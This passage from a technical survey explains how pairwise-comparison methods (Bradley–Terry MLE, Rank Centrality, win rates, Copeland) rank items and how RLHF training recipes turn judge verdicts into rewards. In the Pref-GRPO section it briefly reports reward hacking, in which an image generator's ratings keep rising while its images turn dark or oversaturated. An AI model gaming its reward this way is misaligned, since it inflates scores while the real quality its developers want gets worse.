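where the second sum runs once over each pair. The results enter only through the win totals, because the second sum depends on the schedule and not on who won. Statisticians call the win totals a sufficient statistic. Once we know them and the schedule, the details of who beat whom tell us nothing more about the strengths.

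This holds for any schedule, but only a balanced one guarantees that more wins mean a higher estimate. If judges compare every pair m times, the MLE satisfies

W_i = m Σ_j σ(θ_i − θ_j),

where j runs over all items except i. Adding m/2 to both sides is the same as letting i also play itself m times, since σ(0) = 1/2. The sum on the right then runs over the same items for every i, and it rises with θ_i. The item with more wins therefore has the higher log-strength, and items with equal wins tie.

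When the comparison table is complete and balanced, the MLE ranks items in exactly the same order as their win rates, though it spaces them differently. HodgeRank on margins also gives this order, since it only rescales the win rate. Chen, Gao and Zhang showed that the MLE needs no more comparisons than Rank Centrality to choose the best K items, and usually needs fewer. On such a table, their result applies equally to counting wins.

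Rank Centrality and the Kendall–Wei method can give a different order because they look at who beat whom. Consider a tournament in which four items meet once each:

| Item | Beat | Lost to | Wins | MLE | Rank Centrality | Kendall–Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

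Both eigenvector methods put item 4 above item 3, although item 3 beat it. Item 4's only win was over item 1, which has the highest score, while item 3's only win was over item 4. It seems natural to give more credit for the harder win, but item 4 also lost to items 2 and 3, while item 3 lost to the two top items. In a round-robin, two items face the same opponents apart from each other, so if they have the same number of wins, the one that beat a stronger opponent also lost to a weaker one, and under the BTL model these two differences cancel exactly.

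In the tournament, item 1 beat item 3, item 3 beat item 4, and item 4 beat item 1. If we reverse all three results, each of these items loses one win and gains another, so the totals stay the same. Under the BTL model, the new table is exactly as probable as the old one, whatever the true strengths. But Rank Centrality now gives the four items scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which puts item 3 above item 4. Four equally probable tables have the totals 2, 2, 1 and 1 in this order, and item 3 ranks above item 4 in two of them. So if the model holds, the extra distinctions Rank Centrality makes between items with equal totals are noise.

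Bühlmann and Huber proved a converse in 1963, which Hamilton and colleagues recount. If win totals are a sufficient statistic, reversing a loop of results can never change the probability of a table. The odds must therefore multiply along chains, which is the condition that defines the BTL model. Under any other model of independent comparisons, the pattern of who beat whom contains information beyond the win totals, though a spectral method may not use it well.

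The eigenvector methods can break ties, but they can also rank an item above one with more wins. In a five-team example from Hamilton and colleagues, each of the teams A to E beats every team later in the alphabet, except that A loses to E. The win counts for A to E are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Relative to E, Rank Centrality's scores are 3, 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 1, so E ranks third, above C, even though C won twice as many games and beat E. The MLE's scores, also relative to E, are 7.57, 7.57, 2.75, 1 and 1, which give the same ranking as the win counts.

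Chess tournaments compromise by ranking players on wins and breaking ties with the Sonneborn–Berger score, which adds up the wins of the opponents a player beat. This score is the second pass of the Kendall–Wei method, and for the four-item tournament it gives 3, 2, 1 and 2. Because it only breaks ties, it can't lift a player above one with more wins. Rubinstein showed in 1980 that ranking a round-robin by wins also follows from a set of axioms, so the case for ranking by wins doesn't depend entirely on the BTL model.

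These disagreements matter most in small tables. If the BTL model holds and every pair has been compared enough times, both Rank Centrality and the win rate recover the true order.

### Counting wins without the BTL model

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that counting wins works under much weaker assumptions. The aim is to find the K items with the highest average probability of beating a randomly chosen item. Each pair has r chances to be compared, and each chance results in a comparison with probability p. The win probabilities can take any values, including ones that form cycles.

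Let N = npr, which is approximately the number of comparisons per item, and let Δ be the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th average win probabilities. If

Δ ≥ 8 √( log n / N ),

then the K items with the most wins are the right ones with probability at least 1 − 1/n^14. If the gap is at most 1/7 of the square root, every method fails at least one time in seven on some table of probabilities, and this remains true if all the tables follow the BTL model. Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

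The proof compares the win totals of one item inside the top K and one outside. The difference has an expected value of at least NΔ and is a sum of many independent, bounded terms, so a standard inequality shows that it rarely falls to zero or below. With the constant 8, the probability of this is at most 1/n^16 for any single pair. Summing over the pairs, of which there are fewer than n², gives the overall bound.

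The theorem's constants are too loose for planning how many comparisons to collect. In the earlier example, where 50 of 200 items are twice as strong as the rest, Δ is 1/6 and the theorem requires about 12,200 comparisons per item. When every pair is compared equally often, the MLE's sharper threshold of about 323 also applies to counting wins. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a tighter bound for counting wins and extends it to rankings of more than two items.

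The win rate is robust partly because Shah and Wainwright define the best items as those with the highest average win probability, which is what the win rate estimates. This order matches the usual one whenever a better item does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, as in the BTL model. This condition can fail when the judges are a mixed population, and users of the ranking then have to decide whether they want to rank items by average win probability.

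The theorem is consistent with the simulation in which the win rate had a permanent error, because the extra comparisons are distributed differently. In Shah and Wainwright's model, each additional round gives every pair another chance to be compared, so each item keeps meeting new opponents and its average opponent becomes typical. In the simulation, the extra comparisons all went to the same 60 opponents.

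For an item near the middle of the 400, ranking by win rate is typically off by about 18 places after 32 comparisons against each of 60 fixed opponents, or 1,920 in total. The error falls to about 9 places if a new opponent is drawn at random for each of the 1,920 comparisons. With the 60 fixed opponents, the MLE is off by about 8 places. Drawing opponents at random therefore gives most of the improvement that would come from replacing the win rate with the MLE.

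Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm by Chen and Suh that starts from a spectral score and refines it using the likelihood. They simulated 500 items and tried to recover the top 125. Both methods did this perfectly on data from the BTL model and from a similar model that uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. When they added a single item that always beat a quarter of the others and always lost to the rest, counting was still perfect but Spectral MLE failed. Spectral MLE also often failed on two other kinds of non-BTL data, and it took about 100,000 times as much computing time.

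These failures must come from how Spectral MLE computes its answer, not from the MLE itself. Judges in the simulation compared every pair equally often, so the exact MLE would have ranked the items by number of wins, as counting does, on all the data sets. The failures are a warning about using spectral scores on data that don't fit the model, though they concern only one algorithm.

The results on human data were similar. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which of two pairs of cities were further apart, which of two piano notes was higher, and which text had more spelling mistakes. All three tasks have known answers, and counting found the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE in each. The sets were small, with 16, 10 and 8 items, and the pairs to compare were chosen uniformly at random, which suits the win rate.

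Random assignment can even compensate for a disconnected graph. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* studies a fixed comparison graph whose nodes are randomly assigned items. The paper assumes only that a better item does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The error in ranking by win rate then depends on how many opponents each item has, not on how well the graph is connected.

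For example, suppose we split n items at random into two halves and compare every pair within each half, but none across. The MLE can't put the two halves on a common scale, but win rates are still comparable across them because each half is a random sample of the same items, so the opponents are similar in both. In the special case where the better item wins with the same probability in every pair, however large the gap, the share of pairs that the win rate puts in the wrong order shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as n grows. But if the strong items are in one half and the weak items in the other, the win rates will mix the two groups as if they were equally strong, and the comparisons can't reveal the mistake.

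## What do the scores mean when the comparison model is wrong?

Under the BTL model, the ratio of two items' strengths is the odds that the first beats the second. Real judges may not follow this model. Rank Centrality and the MLE still return positive scores for almost any table of comparisons, so the scores alone don't show that the model has failed. Their meaning then depends on how the table departs from BTL.

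### From BTL to arbitrary probabilities

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Comparison models differ in what they allow for A against C:

| A beats C | Strictest assumption that the table meets |
|---|---|
| 0.931 | BTL |
| 0.938 | Thurstone's model |
| 0.97 | Some other score-difference model |
| 0.75 | Moderate transitivity |
| 0.55 | Weak transitivity |
| 0.4 | None, because the majorities form a cycle |

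Thurstone's model replaces the logistic function in BTL with a normal curve. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive both models by assuming that each annotator sees a response's true value plus a personal error, and picks the response that looks better. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model, while errors from the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, give BTL. The two models are hard to tell apart, and doing so in the example would take several thousand comparisons of A with C.

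Both are score-difference models, in which the probability that i beats j is some non-decreasing function of s_i − s_j. The weaker assumptions drop the scores and only restrict triples. If i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines three conditions on the probability that i beats k:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: it is at least the larger of the other two probabilities, here 0.9.
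- Moderate stochastic transitivity: it is at least the smaller, here 0.6.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: it is at least one half.

Every score-difference model is strongly transitive, but some strongly transitive models are not score-difference models. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers always take the car with the better fuel economy if the difference is large, and otherwise mostly go by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4. In a score-difference model, the first two probabilities would require s_1 − s_2 > s_3 − s_4, which rearranges to s_1 − s_3 > s_2 − s_4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it beats car 3 less often. The model fails because buyers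 choose on two qualities and it gives each car only one score.

Shah and colleagues prove that some strongly transitive tables stay a fixed average distance from every score-difference model, however many items there are. They also cite psychological experiments in which the score-difference models failed but strong transitivity usually held. Under strong transitivity, one can still, in principle, estimate the win probabilities almost as precisely as under BTL. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error is nearly as large as with no assumption.

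### When the order survives

In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) study when ranking methods converge to an optimal ranking, meaning one that disagrees with the comparisons as rarely as possible. They prove that Rank Centrality and HodgeRank do so under BTL. They prove the same for win counting and the MLE under a weaker "low-noise" condition, under which i has a higher average probability of winning than j whenever i beats j more than half the time. They also give a method based on a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that works under an even weaker condition.

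Win counting and the MLE rank items identically when every pair has equal weight, so it makes sense that they share a condition. Strong transitivity implies the low-noise condition, since the better of two items does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

On a complete table, strong transitivity is also enough for Rank Centrality, although Rajkumar and Agarwal's guarantee is limited to BTL. If we let each item draw with itself, so that M_ii = 1/2, the scores satisfy

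π_i Σ_k M_ki = Σ_k π_k M_ik.

The better of two items has a right-hand side at least as large as the other's and total losses no larger, so its score cannot be lower.

When strong transitivity fails, the win rate and Rank Centrality can rank items differently. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The win rate ranks B above C when A beats C more than 70% of the time, but Rank Centrality does so only above 85%. At 75%, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.825, 0.35 and 0.325, which matches the majority order. Rank Centrality gives them 0.70, 0.13 and 0.17, putting C above B because C does better against A, the strongest item. At 55%, both methods put C above B.

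### A worked cycle

Now let C beat A 60% of the time, so that the majorities go in a circle:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| | | | |
| Win rate | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The win rate and Rank Centrality both give the order A, C, B. Their agreement is weak evidence for this order, which contradicts two of the three majorities. The orders A, B, C and C, A, B each contradict only one majority and disagree with fewer comparisons on average, so neither method finds the optimal ranking by Rajkumar and Agarwal's standard.

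No BTL strengths can reproduce the table. The odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so BTL requires odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 2 to 3. Reading the Rank Centrality scores as odds therefore gives false predictions. A's score is 2.3 times B's, although the odds are 9 to 1, and the ratio of A's score to C's implies that A wins 56% of their comparisons, when it wins 40%. HodgeRank's cyclicity ratio for this table is 2/3, so the loop accounts for two thirds of the squared margins and HodgeRank's scores account for the rest.

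Rank Centrality scores still have one meaning that doesn't depend on a model. When every pair has been compared, an item's score is the share of time it would be champion, in the long run, in a contest where the champion faces a random challenger at each step and the winner becomes the next champion. A would be champion 45% of the time. The scores have this meaning because the contest is the same random walk as Rank Centrality's, except in how often it stays in place.

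### Averaging over people who disagree

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups each follow BTL, with strengths of 100, 10 and 1. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Averaged over the groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 61% of the time. In general, a mixed population has win probabilities

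P(i beats j) = Σ_h ω_h σ(θ_i^(h) − θ_j^(h)),

where ω_h is the share of group h, and such a table usually doesn't follow BTL.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a standard reward model learns in this situation. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the verdicts but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied. They prove that with unlimited data on uniformly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score, the learned rewards order responses by their average probability of winning, which is the win rate, or Borda score, over the whole population.

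The win rate doesn't measure how much people care. In an example from the paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Say 20% of the students gain 10 units each from the information and the other 80% lose 1 unit each. The average gain is 1.2 units, but a response that includes the information wins only 20% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so training removes the information.

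A response's Borda score equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings, so however much a person benefits from a response, only its rank for that person counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data, with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while those above were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Alternative 1 had the highest average value, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda score, which peaks just below 0.8.

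The order matches average utility if the hidden context acts like noise of the same kind on every response. Otherwise no algorithm, spectral or not, can guarantee to recover average utility from comparisons alone. It is also debatable whether average utility would be a better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

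The scores can also put a majority's favourite below another option. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. Rank Centrality also puts red first, with a score of 0.46 to blue's 0.43. If green were removed, blue would come first.

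The three blue supporters could change the result by falsely ranking red last. Blue would then have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses voting theory, not measurements, to predict the same weaknesses in reward training, including bland "safe average" answers, the loss of rare but important preferences, and annotators who label strategically.

### Counting majority victories instead

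In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner, the item that beats every other by majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that reward modelling favours such items after a small change to the training data, in which the developer replaces several annotators' votes on a pair with a single label, the majority verdict. The fitted rewards then rank items by the number of opponents they beat by majority, which is known as the Copeland rule.

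This is because the MLE ranks a balanced table by total wins, and after the change each majority victory counts as exactly one win. Blue now has two wins, red has one and green has none. The method needs a label for every pair. It also needs a penalty on large rewards, because a Condorcet winner has no losses left and its log-strength would otherwise be infinite. The gaps between rewards then depend on the penalty. The Copeland rule also discards the margins, so it ties all three items in the worked cycle.

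Xiao and colleagues argue that standard training often follows the Copeland rule already, because developers usually collect only one verdict per pair, and that verdict is automatically the majority for the pair. They offer this as an explanation for the success of training on human feedback. But the majority in the collected labels may differ from the majority in the population. If a randomly chosen person judges each pair of colours once, red's expected number of wins is 1.4 and blue's is 1.2. Averaged over many similar prompts, one-vote labels therefore rank options by win rate. To follow the population's majority, developers would need several votes on each pair.

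Xiao and colleagues also cite a proof that with only three annotators, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one as the number of responses grows. The proof gives little information about how often any particular three responses form a cycle, which matters more for small groups of responses.

### The scores depend on which pairs were compared

If BTL holds, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the scores. If it fails, it also affects what the scores converge to. In the worked cycle, leaving out one pair gives the following strengths, even with unlimited data:

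| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B–C and C–A | 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| A–B and C–A | 9 | 1 | 13.5 |

Each item ranks first in one of the three cases. The BTL model fits perfectly in all three, because a chain of comparisons contains no loop that could be inconsistent with it.

The ranking can also depend on how often judges compare each pair. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the MLE gives the order A, C, B. If they compare B–C and C–A more than four times as often as A–B, it gives the reverse, B, C, A. The original Rank Centrality uses only the win fractions, so its limit depends on which pairs are compared, but not on how often.

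Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general rule. With unlimited data, reward training minimises

Σ m_ij × KL( M_ij , σ(θ_i − θ_j) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true one. The fit is therefore the closest BTL table to the real one, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared.

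They tested this with 16 synthetic items and a small neural network. One set of comparisons followed BTL, and the other came from a table altered so that BTL failed but the closest BTL scores stayed the same. The results were:

| | BTL true | BTL false |
|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, 128 comparisons | 0.242 | 0.253 |
| Error in scores, 131,072 comparisons | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| Error in win probabilities, 128 comparisons | 0.069 | 0.102 |
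| Error in win probabilities, 131,072 comparisons | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores converged equally well in both cases, but under the false model the predicted probabilities stayed off by nearly 7 percentage points on average. So stable scores are not evidence that the model is right. A better check is to test the model's predictions on pairs left out of the fit.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data so that BTL holds. The winning response comes from one source and the losing response from another, independently given the prompt. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Editing the worse response to make the better one breaks this independence, so BTL may fail on the resulting data. With data collected from two independent sources, BTL fits well, but the scores measure how the sources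 differ and are only as meaningful as that difference.

The choice of pairs matters on real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on SHP, and 74% and 75% after training on the two datasets focused on safety. The safety datasets also had poorer coverage of the differences that mattered in the test. The measure of coverage reduces to the algebraic connectivity when each item has its own free score. The experiment shows the effect of coverage, but it cannot show whether people's preferences follow BTL, because the test labels came from another reward model.

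### Several orderings within one model

A single language model can also behave like a mixed population. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), seven open-weight models judged all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared under four prompts and in both orders.

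Chawla and colleagues first measured how far each triple fell short of strong transitivity, and compared the average shortfall with what chance would produce if the verdicts came from a single ordering. The violations were larger than chance would explain, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

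They then fitted a mixture of up to five BTL orderings, each with some added random guessing. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
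| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In 19 of the 28 cases, the fitted mixture used clearly more than one ordering. To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single BTL ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

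The extra orderings may reflect confused knowledge rather than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st by population in its main ordering but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Mixtures of orderings also do not explain every violation. OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest violations on half-lives, but the fit there had only one ordering. The exact number of orderings is uncertain because four of the 28 fits converged poorly and, in tests on synthetic data, the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four.

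When a judge supplies the rewards, taking more samples from it will not always remove an inconsistency. More samples give a more precise estimate of the average over the judge's orderings, but that average can contain cycles.

### A wrong model can still rank usefully

If a reward only has to preserve order, as Sun and colleagues argue, BTL isn't essential. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the reward. In more than 12,000 training runs, with six base models and two datasets, this was an effective alternative to the BTL loss. If opponents are chosen at random, the classifier estimates the response's win rate, so it is trained toward the same order as a reward fitted with the BTL loss on balanced data.

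The argument is convincing for responses that differ clearly in quality. Strong transitivity is enough to preserve the ranking on a complete table, and moderate violations are mostly likely to misorder items that are close together. In Chawla and colleagues' data, with the prompt and order fixed, the average shortfall from strong transitivity was 0.0002 to 0.09 above chance, measured in win probability, depending on the model and task.

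The argument doesn't show that the gaps between scores are meaningful. On a complete, balanced table, the MLE's log-strengths can still be read as a summary of the win rates. Fang and colleagues note that, among all tables with the same average win probabilities, the BTL table has the highest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond those averages. In the worked cycle, the MLE puts A 0.83 above B in log-strength, which reflects their win rates of 0.65 and 0.35, but the actual log-odds of A beating B are 2.2.

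## How do training runs turn pairwise verdicts into rewards today?

Published recipes for training on a judge's comparisons reward each response in a group based on its wins or its average rating, except for one experiment with Rank Centrality. They differ mainly in which pairs they compare, which determines whether an average treats the responses evenly.

### All pairs and the win rate

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a game-theoretic reason for using the win rate. Its algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), doesn't assume that responses have underlying strengths, so preferences may form cycles. In the game, two players each submit a response to the same prompt, and the judge's preference is the payoff. A minimax winner is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time.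 One always exists, even if no single response beats all the others.

The usual way to find such a mixture is to train two models against each other, which is unstable. SPO needs only one. The game is symmetric, so two copies that start out identical and follow the same update rule stay identical. At step t, the reward of response y is

r_t(y) = average of 2 P(y beats y′) − 1 over responses y′ from the current model.

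This is y's win rate against the model's own responses, rescaled to range from −1 to 1. One can estimate it by sampling a fresh group of responses and comparing every pair.

Since the opponents come from the model itself, the reward changes as the model changes. Take the earlier cycle, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. If a response draws with copies of itself, the win rates are:

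| Model's mix of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At first A earns the most, so training makes A more common. Once most responses are A, C earns more because it beats A. The last row shows the minimax winner, where no response has an advantage. A fixed reward that ranked A first would have kept pushing the model towards A.

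Swamy and colleagues prove that, for suitable update rules, the average of the models over the course of training approaches a minimax winner, though the final model may not. In a test with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the right mixture almost exactly, while a policy trained on a BTL reward model usually settled on one option. They also trained simulated robots, comparing each attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. When they flipped some verdicts at random, SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, probably because it has no fitted model to average out the errors. They left language models to future work.

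In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train image generators using the all-pairs win rate as the reward. They do this because a model that rates similar images one at a time gives them nearly equal ratings, and GRPO then exaggerates the small differences by dividing by the tiny standard deviation. For example, ratings of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. They blame this effect for reward hacking, in which the ratings keep rising while the images turn unnaturally dark or oversaturated. They report an overall gain of 5.84% on UniGenBench, their own 600-prompt test of how well images match their prompts.

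Win rates alone don't remove the amplification, because GRPO standardises them too. If eight images are equally good and the judge picks each pair's winner at random, the advantages still normally have a standard deviation of 1. The case for win rates must therefore be that verdicts are more reliable than small differences between ratings. Some evidence suggests that such differences are unreliable. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate the same group of responses several times, and a response's ratings varied between repeats about as much as ratings varied between responses.

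### A ring of neighbours

Comparing every pair in a large group takes many judge calls. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA sampled 16 responses per prompt and arranged them in a ring. The judge compared each response only with the next one, which took 16 comparisons instead of 120. Every response appeared once in first position and once in second, so a constant advantage for either position affected all of them equally.

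The reward is based on the judge's scores rather than bare wins. The judge reads two responses, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's base reward is the average of its ratings from its two comparisons. If both responses get the same rating, the ranking score s breaks the tie by adding 3.5 − s to the first response's rating and subtracting it from the second's. For example, two responses rated 4 with a ranking score of 3 end up with 4.5 and 3.5.

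The ring compares each response only with its two neighbours. If the judge reported only wins, a response's average would depend heavily on those neighbours, as it did for B and C in the running example. A rating on a fixed scale depends less on them, and NVIDIA trained the judge to reproduce reference ratings as well as rankings. If the ratings were fully independent of the neighbours, the ring would rate every response twice. Averaging does not correct for any tendency of the judge to rate a response higher when it appears beside a poor one.

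NVIDIA then adds terms for length. Within a group, the response with the shortest reasoning gains half a point over the one with the longest, and the same applies to final answers. The responses with the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each get another half point if their base reward is in the top fifth of the group. These terms reduced verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Their weights depend on the 1-to-5 scale, so anyone who replaced the ratings with another kind of score would have to reset them.

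The finished model scored 67.7 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 57.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size. That score reflects the whole training process, so we can't use it to measure how much the ring loses relative to comparing all pairs. We also can't use the 4.3-fold variance calculated earlier for a ring of 16, because it applies to log-strengths fitted to wins, not to averaged ratings.

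### One reference response

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare every response with a single reference, or pivot. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this design against judging all pairs, using groups of eight responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 1,000 chat prompts and used the same model as the judge. For each pair, the judge rated both responses from 0 to 10, and a response's reward was its average rating.

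The pivot was one of the eight responses, chosen at random. Judging each pair in both orders takes 14 calls with a pivot and 56 for all pairs, although the paper's results table counts only 28 for all pairs. The trained models had these win rates, in percent:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
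| Each response rated alone | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All triples | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs did better than using the pivot on all three tests. The gap is clearest on the hard prompts, where the margins of error are about ±0.8 points and training with the pivot did not improve on the untrained model. On creative writing, the margins of error overlap.

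In a pivot design, the comparisons form a star graph with the pivot at the center. The seven other responses all face the pivot, so their averages are comparable, but the pivot's average comes from seven different opponents and isn't comparable with theirs. Suppose the pivot has strength 4, one response has strength 5 and six have strength 1. The strongest response beats the pivot 56% of the time, while the pivot wins 75% of its own comparisons on average. If the score counts only wins, the pivot therefore has a higher expected score than the strongest response. Ratings reduce this problem and also distinguish the seven responses more finely, since a single win-or-loss verdict could only give each of them a 0 or a 1.

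Zhang and colleagues also found that a single reference did worse than all pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips using search and map tools, with groups of eight responses and five ways of choosing the pairs. Their reference was the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. The judge scored each pair in both orders, so the number of judge calls is twice the number of pairs:

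| Design | Pairs compared | Win rate against a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| One reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

In the Swiss system, each round pairs responses with the same win-loss record. The seeded knockout first compares every response with the reference, then uses the results to keep strong responses from meeting in the early rounds. It did nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons, and even did better on two of the five kinds of trip-planning task.

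All five designs convert the result to a rank. The best of N responses gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between. When every pair is compared and the verdicts contain no ties or cycles, this reward equals the response's win rate.

Zhang and colleagues also report a much larger gain over ordinary GRPO with separate ratings, 41.8% against 16.4%. But their pairwise judge was given the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer, while the judge for ordinary GRPO was given only the answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra input.

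### Repeated knockouts

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use repeated knockouts without seeding. They shuffle eight responses into four pairs and advance the winners of each round until one remains, which takes seven judge calls. A response earns one point per win. After several knockouts with new random draws, they rescale the points to between 0 and 1 within the group and add 1 if the response follows the required format.

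A single knockout treats the responses unevenly. A response that loses in the first round gets one comparison, while the overall winner gets three. Random draws even this out on average, since every response is equally likely to meet any other in the first round. The expected points therefore put responses in the right order under the BTL model, but they space them differently from win rates. For the four responses in the running example, rescaling the expected scores from 0 to 1 gives:

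| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Knockout points | 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0 |

Knockouts separate the best response more clearly from the rest because it also collects points in the later rounds.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports. On Deep Research Bench, a test of such reports, three knockouts (21 judge calls) scored 52.28 after one pass through the training data, compared with 46.25 for the win rate over all pairs (28 calls). Training took 68 hours instead of 89. But the advantage did not last:

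| Reward | Judge calls | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, win rate | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

Each row comes from a single training run. The scores go up and down with no clear pattern as knockouts are added, although more knockouts should make the reward less noisy. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Random variation between runs seems at least as likely, and could also explain the six-point gain over all pairs.

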